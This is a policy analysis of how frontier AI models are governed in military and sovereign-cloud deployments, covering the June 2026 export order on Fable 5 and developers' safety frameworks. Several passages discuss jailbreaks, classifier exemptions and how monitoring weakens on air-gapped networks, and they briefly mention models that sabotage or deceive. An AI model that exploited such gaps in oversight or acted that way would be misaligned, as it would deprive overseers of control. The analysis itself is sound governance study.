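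Surveillance law is firmer because much of it is statute. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order to intercept Americans' communications inside the United States. Executive Order 12333 and the procedures under it limit what military intelligence agencies may collect and keep about Americans. These rules do little to limit government purchases of records from data brokers, the practice that worried Anthropic most. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 that would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

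People whose records an agency misuses could sue if they learned of the misuse. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance programme by lawyers, journalists and activists because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. Someone whose phone appears among millions in a model's prompt would have the same difficulty showing that it was there.

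Inspectors general, the auditors inside each department, have a legal right to documents and staff cleared to see classified information. The Pentagon's inspector general could therefore read prompts that no developer will ever see. The office has been willing to investigate the department's leadership. In December 2025 it reported that Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen from his personal phone over Signal, a commercial messaging app.

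The Pentagon inspector general's independence is limited. The secretary of defense can stop an investigation that involves intelligence or operational plans if he decides that national security requires it, though he has to explain why to Congress. The president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others. The inspector general usually produces a report with recommendations, which the department's leaders can decline to follow. I think this is still the most promising check on an analyst or a unit that breaks the rules, though it is much weaker against a programme that the secretary supports.

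Congress can overrule the secretary. It can forbid a use by statute, refuse to fund it, or demand classified briefings. Its annual defence authorisation acts already deal with autonomous weapons, mostly by requiring information. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees when it changes Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029, and the act for 2026 requires notice of waivers under the directive. A committee that reads these reports and notices could learn of a policy change fairly soon, but none of the three provisions requires a human to approve a strike.

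The 2025 act comes closer to setting a limit on AI in the use of nuclear weapons. It states as national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use them. Congress can evidently agree on a principle when the stakes are high enough, but it has been much slower to do so for ordinary weapons and purchased data. Axios reported in April 2026 that Congress's work on military AI had stalled.

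The Anthropic dispute tested congressional oversight. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell several committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they were inadequate. He sent six identical letters that contained no such discussion. The committees did not ask for one, and government lawyers cited this to argue that the omission was harmless. Lin rejected the argument, but the question reached her only because a company with billions of dollars at stake sued. After a breach of Directive 3000.09, there might be nobody with both the evidence and the right to sue.

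### Who should set the limits?

The government's first argument is about accountability. Voters can replace a president or member of Congress who allows too much surveillance, but not an AI executive such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei. A handful of companies make the most capable models. If each could forbid lawful military uses, their executives would have a large influence on national defense without seeing the intelligence, bearing responsibility for casualties or answering to anyone but their owners.

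The reasons for letting Anthropic impose its two bans would also apply to other suppliers, at least where the bans rest on the company's values. Another company could forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally, or to enforce a law that its founder disliked, and people who like Anthropic's bans might object to those restrictions.

Anthropic's supporters reply that a supplier may decline to sell, and that the Pentagon's authority over military operations does not oblige a company to make whatever the Pentagon wants. If the company offers a product only for some uses, they argue, the department can turn it down and buy elsewhere. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists Leon Panetta, a former secretary of defense, and groups of former service secretaries and retired senior officers among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Their opposition to the company's exclusion does not necessarily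 mean they want suppliers to set military policy.

A developer may also know best how its product fails. Aircraft manufacturers publish maximum loads, and few air forces would call that a veto over their operations. Amodei presented the ban on autonomous warfare similarly, as a judgment that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets alone. The comparison works less well for mass surveillance, where Anthropic's larger fear was that the model would be too effective. That concern rests on a political judgment, in which a developer has no special expertise.

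Even on reliability, the developer's knowledge is incomplete. It knows how the model behaves in its own tests, while the military knows the mission, the other safeguards and the consequences of doing nothing. A commander might reasonably use an imperfect model against incoming missiles if the alternative were to let them land. This is a reason to give the military all the developer's test results and warnings and let it decide, but a much weaker one if the officials who decide are also cutting back on testing.

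A developer's restrictions constrain the government more when it has no other supplier. While the Pentagon had only Claude on its classified networks, Anthropic's terms came close to being a rule for all AI work on those networks, and the government had a fair complaint. When there are several suppliers, one company's refusal limits only the use of its own product, which weakens the government's best argument against letting a developer refuse.

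The argument from democracy supports the Pentagon's right to reject Anthropic's terms, but it doesn't justify punishing a company for explaining those terms in public, since voters need to hear such disputes to hold anyone accountable. The elected government also includes Congress, which has never voted on whether the military may use AI to assemble profiles of Americans from purchased data. If Congress wrote either ban into law, it would apply to every agency the law named, whichever company supplied the model, and no executive would have to take a commander's call in the middle of an operation. Someone with access to the network would still have to detect violations.

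## Who controls a model in another country's sovereign cloud?

Control is usually split between the local operator, which decides who may use the running copy, and American companies and the US government, which decide whether a newer copy arrives. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from customers everywhere, and most of them waited almost three weeks before they regained access to either model.

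Foreign governments fear that US authorities will read the data they keep in American clouds or that someone will cut off their access, and these fears extend to AI models. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after President Trump imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The developer fears being unable to see what a foreign government does with its model. Satisfying both sides is hard because a disconnected installation that protects a ministry from a remote shut-off also prevents the developer from seeing or stopping misuse.

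### Four services

In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public employees. It would run in Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that operates Microsoft's Azure technology in German data centres and planned to install 4,000 AI processors. OpenAI planned to launch the service in 2026, and SAP (2025) published the same plan with an endorsement from Microsoft's chief executive. These announcements are not evidence that officials use the service today.

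Delos would run the service, so its staff would be best placed to read prompts or close an account. Microsoft would supply the cloud software and OpenAI the models. On commercial Azure, Microsoft does not share prompts with OpenAI. If Delos does the same, OpenAI would not see German officials' prompts. The contracts that would determine who sees prompts, and would apply OpenAI's usage policy to the ministries, are not public.

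Customers across the EU can now buy Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which works independently of the company's other regions, according to Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU*. The announced models are modest. Amazon's *Sovereignty without compromise* promises Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's own smaller models, and some open-weight models "in the coming months". The open-weight ones come from OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI, according to Fröhlich and Söldner, in *AWS Sovereign Cloud*. Neither Claude nor OpenAI's proprietary GPT models are among these additions. (The documentation from AWS refers customers to a general table of models by region, which a buyer should check.)

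Amazon promises "Zero Operator Access" for Mantle, its new software for running models in a sovereign cloud, meaning that Amazon's staff cannot read what customers send. European ministries want this protection, but a service with no operator access could not offer Fable 5 under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the rule carries "real costs for us with customers". Its newer scheme for customers that cannot accept outside reviewers might fit, but it would leave a ministry to monitor its own use.

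OpenAI gives up most of its control over open-weight models when it releases them. It released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under a permissive licence, with a usage policy that requires little more than obeying the law. A European agency using one of them on Amazon's cloud would be subject mainly to Amazon's terms.

Microsoft also sells a disconnected version of its sovereign cloud. In February 2026 it announced that customers could run large models this way through its Foundry Local product. Microsoft did not promise OpenAI's proprietary models in that announcement. The customer or a local partner runs the machines and holds the prompts, and Microsoft's influence depends on updates and support.

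The best-known product for defence ministries is the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud. BWI, the German armed forces' IT company, chose it in May 2025 and planned to run it in its own data centres. Later that year, NATO's IT agency and the British Ministry of Defence signed contracts with Google for sovereign cloud technology. Google offers Gemini on the air-gapped product, but neither the models these buyers use nor any contractual restrictions on weapons or surveillance are public.

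| Service | Frontier models | Who runs it | Who could read prompts | Whose terms apply | Who can suspend access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI for Germany (launch planned for 2026) | OpenAI's; versions not public | Delos Cloud, on Microsoft's technology | Probably Delos; details not public | Contracts among SAP, Microsoft and OpenAI; not public | Delos directly; Microsoft and OpenAI can withhold updates |
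| AWS European Sovereign Cloud (on sale) | Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models announced | Amazon's European subsidiaries | On Mantle, no Amazon staff, by Amazon's account | Amazon's, plus each model's licence | Amazon |
| Microsoft's disconnected cloud (on sale) | Large models the customer installs | The customer or a partner | The customer or its partner | Microsoft's software terms and the model's licence | The customer or partner; Microsoft can withhold updates |
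| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped (sold to defence bodies) | Gemini offered; defence use not confirmed | The customer, a partner or Google | Whoever runs it | Negotiated contracts; not public | Whoever runs it; Google can withhold updates |

### Could American authorities read the prompts?

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the server is. Investigators still need a warrant or another valid order, and the act does not require a provider to break encryption that it cannot undo. The act is used mainly in criminal investigations. American intelligence agencies have relied on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to make US companies help them collect foreigners' communications.

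In June 2025, French senators asked a Microsoft executive, under oath, whether he could guarantee that citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. American authorities have the legal power to demand such data, but there is little public evidence that they have used it against a European government's cloud.

A ministry's exposure to American court orders for its data depends on who holds that data. In the European Sovereign Cloud, Amazon's German subsidiary holds it, and an American court might decide that the parent company controls the subsidiary. SAP's Delos is less exposed, but American courts may still be able to reach it, because they can also issue orders to foreign companies with enough business in the United States, and SAP has a great deal. If a defence ministry runs its own disconnected installation,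 Microsoft or Google has no data to hand over.

Under the EU's data protection regulation, by contrast, a foreign court order alone does not justify sending personal data abroad, so a provider that obeys one side's law could break the other's. The regulation mostly does not cover defence and national security work, where the host country's secrecy laws restrict disclosure instead, often under threat of prison.

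Encryption protects a ministry's prompts to a model less than it protects the ministry's stored files. The ministry can hold the only keys to its files, but the model has to process prompts in readable form. The confidentiality of a prompt therefore depends on whether the service keeps a copy afterwards and whether any of the operator's staff could access the machine's memory while the model is running.

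### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes it as essentially Mythos with guardrails for public use. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national, in any country, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees and, by HSF Kramer's account, gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running.

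The government argued that Fable was dangerous and that Anthropic had refused to deal with the danger. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, a company trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official cited Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic answered that the technique had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without it.

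The company that demonstrated the jailbreak was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud. Amazon's demonstration may therefore have led to the order that cut off its own cloud customers' access to a model.

Even if the government's account is right, it is odd that the order applied only to foreigners. If the guardrails had failed, an American criminal could get round them as easily as a Russian spy, and a British hospital's security team was no threat to anyone. The most likely explanation is that export law was the quickest tool available. It lets the department restrict what foreigners receive, and Congress has passed no law for recalling a model from Americans.

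### What happened to customers abroad

Buying through a large cloud company did not protect customers from losing access. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds among the places where access had to be restored.

The order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which is presumably why some organisations kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given the preview to roughly 200 early testers. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names two that kept access, the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. Both are American, so they are poor evidence about whether foreign testers did too.

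ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, seems to have lost the prospect of using Anthropic's Mythos model before it had started using it. Some reports say the agency lost access, which is probably too strong. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates Anthropic's offer to early June, and Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes talks on secure access that were still going on after the offer.

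Allied governments responded to the US export controls on Anthropic with diplomacy. The European Commission said the controls should not discriminate (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The EU had to negotiate with the White House rather than with the company that makes the model (The Next Web, 2026, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*). Britain also asked for an exemption but, despite its close intelligence ties with Washington, was reportedly told there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*).

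On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction. Anthropic said it could now supply the model to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide the next day. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos* reports that only a set of US organisations had regained access to Mythos, and that Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

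According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic promised in return a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak in over 99 per cent of cases, US government access to frontier models before release, and reports of malicious activity. A foreign ministry using Claude might reasonably ask whether those reports could include its prompts.

An ally went without access to a model again after the June order. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that the company had declined to submit the model to the UK's AI Security Institute before release, though comparable American bodies had it. The decision was reportedly Anthropic's own, and it is unclear whether the US government had any part in it.

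The current rule is hard to determine from outside the administration and the companies. In early August the government reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for new frontier models and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for Lawfare, asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner's piece for the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. On the day of the Mythos exemption, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to launch the model broadly.

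Conner works for a think tank that opposes the administration, but he concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. Whatever the motive, a ministry abroad that plans around an American model now has to allow for a US government decision that it may not be able to predict or appeal.

### Is using a model abroad an export?

The legal basis of the June order was shaky, at least for people who only send prompts. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an immediate licence requirement on one company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for the order, a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thinks the worry about foreign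 spies was based on fact, but it knows of no precedent for applying the military-intelligence rule to every foreigner in every country.

The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

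Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar view by looking at what the user receives. A user who prompts Fable gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. The department might reply that a foreign laboratory can train a copy on the answers to millions of questions, a method known as distillation. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export of its source code, even though people can, with effort, work backwards from the program to the source. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued over the order, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so there was little chance of an early ruling.

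Under export law, the US government has a strong claim to control a shipment of model weights to a sovereign cloud in Germany, but a doubtful one over a civil servant in Berlin who uses a service hosted in Virginia. If Google sends a copy of Gemini's weights to a German army data centre, something of value has left the United States, physically or electronically. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law, and the Harvard essay agrees that access to them probably counts as releasing technology. A disconnected installation is therefore the easiest kind for the US government to prevent, though it is the hardest to switch off once it is running.

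No standing rule specifically covers model weights, because the Trump administration dropped the Biden-era rule that would have put them on a control list. The June letter shows how quickly that could change for one company.

Export licences can also restrict who may use an item and for what. A developer that cannot monitor how a foreign military uses its model might welcome such conditions, because a breach would be a matter between governments and not only a contract dispute. But the US government would set these conditions, and an administration that considers "any lawful use" the right standard for its own military is unlikely to write Anthropic's red lines into a licence for another country's military.

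### The EU AI Act's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold, installed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. The act would not cover a German army system that uses Gemini to identify tanks in satellite images, but it would cover a police system that uses the same model to search for suspects, as well as a product sold for both purposes.

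A system's purpose can also change. If the army lends its image system to the police to look for a missing child, the act covers that use, and whoever uses the system this way must make sure it complies. On a secret network, an outside regulator would have difficulty finding out about the change.

The exclusion applies to systems, meaning finished products. The act has separate duties for developers that put general-purpose models on the European market, such as documenting the model and, for the most capable ones, assessing serious risks. OpenAI still has these duties for a commercially available model even if one of its customers is a defence ministry. But the duties concern the model in general, and OpenAI can't use them to see what the ministry does with its copy.

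A use that falls outside the act is still subject to the law of war, the country's own constitution and surveillance laws, and any terms the ministry signed with the developer. European customers also fear losing access to American models, and the act gives them no right to keep receiving them.

### Could a local copy go on running?

The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) presents a white paper in which Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommend running frontier AI locally to protect against a "foreign kill switch". They think Britain cannot build a competing frontier model and that local copies are the realistic alternative. As far as is known, none of the services described above hosted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in June, so nobody has tested the idea under an actual order.

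Suppose the German army has Gemini running on air-gapped machines and Washington forbids all further supply. Nothing would change at first. The June letter required licences for exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. Similar wording might stop the army from moving the weights to a second data centre, but it would not clearly forbid running them where they already were. Google might have to end the contract, but a government that thought its security depended on the model would probably keep using it.

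A model can also stop working for less visible reasons. Cloud software often relies on licence files or security certificates that expire after a fixed period and have to be reissued. The model's weights may also be encrypted. Google and Nvidia have promoted a technique called confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data unreadable to everyone outside it. It can hide a customer's prompts from the operator and Google's weights from the customer. That is about as much as the technology can do to reassure both sides, but if the machines need a new key from Google after a restart, Google could keep the model from running again by withholding it. A buyer should find out which keys and certificates expire, and whether its own staff can renew them.

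Updates become a problem over the following months. Amazon says that, in an extreme case, authorised EU-resident staff of its European cloud could use a copy of the source code to maintain the service. That could keep the servers patched for some time, but it would not produce a better model, because the data, specialists and computing power needed to train one remain with the developer.

Hardware wears out fairly slowly. If, for illustration, 5 per cent of Delos's planned 4,000 processors failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 3,400 would still work after three years. Adding capacity would be harder, since the most capable chips come largely from American designers and the US government licenses many of their exports.

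In some countries, US chip rules now favour American-run clouds over local ones. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting. Malaysia's government could therefore need a US licence to equip its own disconnected cloud, while an American company building a cloud region nearby might not. The Commerce Department says in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop restricted customers from using American chips through data centres in third countries. This is a real problem, and American ownership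 makes it easier to police, but the rule also makes those five countries more dependent on American operators if they want AI that can't be switched off from abroad.

A frozen model would probably fall behind open-weight models within a year or two, so a customer that lost its American supplier could switch to one of those. A developer loses control of weights once it has published them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues more broadly that export controls work only where there is something physical to intercept. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the American framework for frontier models does not apply to open models, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

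The machines need enough memory to hold the model, however. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. The largest G6 machine that Amazon lists for its European Sovereign Cloud has eight Nvidia L4 processors with 24 gigabytes each, or 192 gigabytes in all. A customer could spread the model over several machines and accept slower answers, or choose a smaller model.

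Woodward and Rogoyski also see a political limit to using Chinese open models as a fallback. The United States has reportedly considered restricting these models at home. If it asked its allies to do the same, it would have a say over both their main supply and their fallback. The United States could not delete copies its allies had already downloaded, but a British ministry might find it awkward to base its cyber defence on Chinese software against US wishes.

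They also recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. The events of June support their view that contracts are weak, since no promise from Anthropic could have overridden the Commerce Department. A promise from Washington would be worth more, but the US government would have to keep it during a security scare, and in June it refused even to exempt Britain. The guarantee would be more useful if it covered what a disconnected installation needs to keep working, such as certificates, spare parts and a final copy of the weights, and the customer received these before any dispute began.

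## Do the developers' safety frameworks cover these deployments?

The developers' safety frameworks cover these deployments only partly, and mostly by implication. A safety framework is a developer's published commitments on testing and safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. None of the six frameworks discussed here is known to contain a specific rule for copies of models in classified clouds.

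The frameworks also cover different harms from those in the contract dispute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and separate research. It names chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. An agency that used Claude for mass surveillance would break the usage policy, but Anthropic would not have broken its safety framework.

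Some of these catastrophic risks come from misuse, where a person uses a working model to do harm. Others come from what researchers call misalignment, where the model itself misbehaves, such as by sabotaging work or deceiving its users. Background checks on analysts help prevent misuse but not misalignment.

### How firm the commitments are

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace.

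A classified deployment could therefore fall short of the recommended safeguards without breaking any promise. Anthropic's plans for itself are firmer. It intends to keep its existing protections against biological misuse, including classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, and a named officer must review major contracts for consistency with the policy. That review would presumably cover a contract to supply an intelligence agency.

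California's SB 53 gives safety frameworks some legal force by requiring large developers to publish them and comply with them, but a vague framework is easy to comply with.

### Does a classified copy count as a deployment?

Companies revise their safety frameworks often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The table uses the latest of those and 2025 versions of the other five frameworks, which may have changed since. "None known" means no public rule or report is known, though a contract or classified document may contain one.

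| Framework and version | Government-only or classified copies | Safeguards | Vetted users | Published reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | No specific rule; risk reports must cover "publicly deployed" models and some internal ones | Classifiers, access controls, attack testing, threat intelligence and security for the weights | Trusted users can be exempt from classifiers | Risk reports every three to six months; no separate system card for Claude Gov known |
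| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Covers models deployed externally and major changes in deployment conditions; no classified rule known | Enough to reduce the risk of severe harm before a highly capable model is deployed | Limiting access to trusted users counts as a safeguard | Results for major deployments; none known for a classified one |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3, September 2025 | Main pre-release review applies to "general availability"; no classified rule known | A documented safety argument that a company body approves | No specific exemption known | Reports on public Gemini models; none known for air-gapped copies |
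| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | No classified rule known | Filters for biological and chemical weapons questions, among others | Government agencies may get functions that the public does not | None known for government versions |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Written mainly for Microsoft's own models; no classified rule known | Mitigations before deployment if a model has high-risk capabilities | Early release to trusted users is one option | None known for classified regions |
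| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Covers frontier models that Amazon develops; no classified rule known | Safeguards before deployment if a model crosses a danger threshold | None known | None known for classified regions |

Claude Gov doesn't fit well into Anthropic's categories of "publicly deployed" and internal models. Anthropic restricted access to people who work in classified environments (*Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, 2025), so it is a stretch to call the models "publicly deployed". They are not internal either, because their users don't work for Anthropic. Yet when Anthropic (2026) introduced its risk reports in February, it said they covered "all our deployed models", which would naturally include Claude Gov.

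Anthropic may regard the analysis of its public models as sufficient. It announced that Claude Gov had undergone the same safety testing as every other Claude model. That is useful evidence about the weights at delivery, but it does not cover the safeguards around them afterwards. Anthropic (2026) reported on both weights and safeguards in a single system card, which described Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. It could describe a government configuration in the same way, at least in outline.

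SB 53 defines deployment more broadly, as making a model available to a third party for use, and an agency is a third party. A developer that deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a report on it. But the developer may redact the report to protect national security, and the law does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract.

Of the six frameworks, OpenAI's seems the easiest to apply to a classified network. Its 2025 text covers changes in deployment conditions that make an earlier safety analysis inapplicable. Moving a model to a network where the company's normal monitoring may not work looks like such a change. OpenAI could reply that its safety stack moves with the model, but somebody at the company should still have had to consider whether the earlier analysis applied.

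Google's wording is less helpful because a Gemini model on one ministry's air-gapped machines is not generally available. Google will usually have reviewed the same model for public release. But if the safety argument in that review relied on filters, it no longer applies to the government's copy once Google has helped loosen them, as its Pentagon contract reportedly requires.

xAI went furthest towards treating government as a reason for fewer restrictions. In its 2025 framework it suggested that it might offer a future Grok's full functionality only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. That could be a sensible way to keep a dangerous capability away from the public, but it leaves open what an agency must do to earn the trust.

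Microsoft and Amazon host many of these models but did not train them. If their frameworks apply only to models they develop, Claude on Amazon's cloud depends on Anthropic's framework, even though Amazon and the integrator are better placed to see whether anyone follows it.

### A biodefence laboratory

Suppose scientists at a government laboratory want to know whether an existing vaccine would protect against an altered form of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. They ask a model which changes to the virus would let it escape the antibodies the vaccine produces. The answer could help them design a better vaccine, but it could also help someone else make the virus more dangerous.

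On the commercial service, a recent Claude model would probably not answer. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked help with a grant application for research on this virus. The proposal was for gain-of-function work, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, in this case transmissibility and the ability to evade immunity. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could lead to better vaccines and treatments.

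Anthropic has become stricter because its models have improved. It considers 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. The safeguards on those models were aimed mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. Anthropic can no longer give the same assurance about its current models, so Fable 5 restricts a wide range of questions with both peaceful and military uses. Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards.

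A laboratory with a model copy from 2025 would therefore need less protection and get less help. The difficulty arises when the laboratory asks for a current model.

Under Anthropic's policy, protections against biological misuse include access controls "for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards", but the current text does not define a trusted user. In non-binding plans published in 2024, Anthropic proposed to judge partners on their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their use was. The policy it adopted that October was more specific about what replaced the full safeguards for sufficiently trusted users, requiring a combination of access controls and monitoring.

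With an exemption, the classifier would no longer block the scientists' question or the model's answer, though the model might still refuse because of its training. If the laboratory used Anthropic's own online service, the company could also keep the exchange, look for odd patterns and withdraw one scientist's exemption. On a classified network, Anthropic could do none of this. Unless the agency monitored its own users, vetting would be almost the only remaining protection against misuse.

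The case for the exemption is good. Governments have to study dangerous pathogens to prepare for attacks, and the laboratory's scientists already have the training, equipment and virus samples that a novice lacks. In the United States, staff who handle the most dangerous pathogens must pass a federal security check. The example is plausible, because Amodei wrote in February that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to deploy models at the National Laboratories, some of which do biodefence research. A guarded, air-gapped installation may also protect the weights from thieves better than an ordinary data centre.

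The risk also depends on how many people have access. If, for illustration, one user in 100,000 would use the answers to make a weapon, a public service with ten million users would have about 100 such people. A laboratory with 200 exempt staff would have roughly a 1 in 500 chance of having even one. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in 2025, it similarly argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people having unguarded access.

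The calculation leaves out what each person could do. A malicious novice with a good answer still has to obtain a virus and learn to grow it, whereas a malicious scientist at the laboratory already has most of what is needed. A government scientist has probably carried out a biological attack before. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that they were sent by Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had passed the vetting to work at the Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins died before the government could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from.

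If the operator removes a classifier from a copy of the model that serves the whole network, the exemption also extends to everyone else who can reach that copy. With 20,000 users, the expected number of dangerous people in the example rises from 0.002 to 0.2.

Outsiders would have little chance of noticing. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact risk reports to comply with national security restrictions, and its external reviewers may not disclose such matters. Anthropic must tell readers that it has redacted something, but it might be able to justify the redaction only in very general terms. Other governments would also find it hard to tell whether the laboratory was working on vaccines or weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention permits work on pathogens for protective purposes but has no inspectors to check what the work is for.

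An exemption for a current model seems defensible if it is limited to named staff, a defined project and a separate copy of the model, and if someone outside the project reads the logs. A general exemption for "government users" does not seem defensible. The frameworks would allow Anthropic or xAI to grant either kind, and the public would probably not learn which one the company had chosen.

### Commitments that depend on continuing observation

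Some of the protections that Anthropic listed for its more capable models in its February 2026 risk report are easier to maintain behind an air gap than others. Weight security and access controls still work, though the operator and agency run them. Anthropic can pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks in the commercial version and use what it learns to train the next government model. Real-time classifiers can run on a closed network if the customer accepts them. But offline monitoring, threat intelligence and rapid response require someone to watch what users do and report problems to the people who can fix them.

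Under Anthropic's 2024 plans, once a monitoring system or an outside researcher found a new jailbreak, engineers would retrain the classifier on it, then test and install the new version. If that took too long, they would change the model's standing instructions in the meantime, and they would warn partners who might face the same attack.

If someone discovers the jailbreak on the public internet, Anthropic can retrain the classifier quickly, but the Pentagon's testing and notice rules could keep the new version off a classified network for weeks. During that time, any user who had read about the jailbreak elsewhere could try it on the classified network. The integrator could change the standing instructions sooner, if someone warned it.

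A jailbreak first discovered inside the network is harder to deal with. The agency may not recognise it, or may be unable to send Anthropic the prompt. The same weakness would then remain in Anthropic's commercial models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers nine months of misuse by groups the company could observe, and a similar group on a classified network would not normally appear in such a report.

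The same policy requires Anthropic to keep its practices in line with its risk reports or disclose noteworthy deviations. Anthropic can only disclose the deviations it finds, and it can miss them even on its own systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August risk report disclosed that the bioweapon classifiers had been off for contractors' exchanges for eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapse, but it operated those safeguards itself. On a customer's closed network, an accidental settings change could go unnoticed for at least as long.

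OpenAI may be able to respond better to a new jailbreak on the Pentagon's classified networks if its cleared staff can install new classifiers and read what they flag. Google and xAI have not publicly explained how they would respond to one. Less is known about these three companies' arrangements than about Anthropic's, and they matter more now that Claude is nearly gone from those networks.

### When the model itself misbehaves

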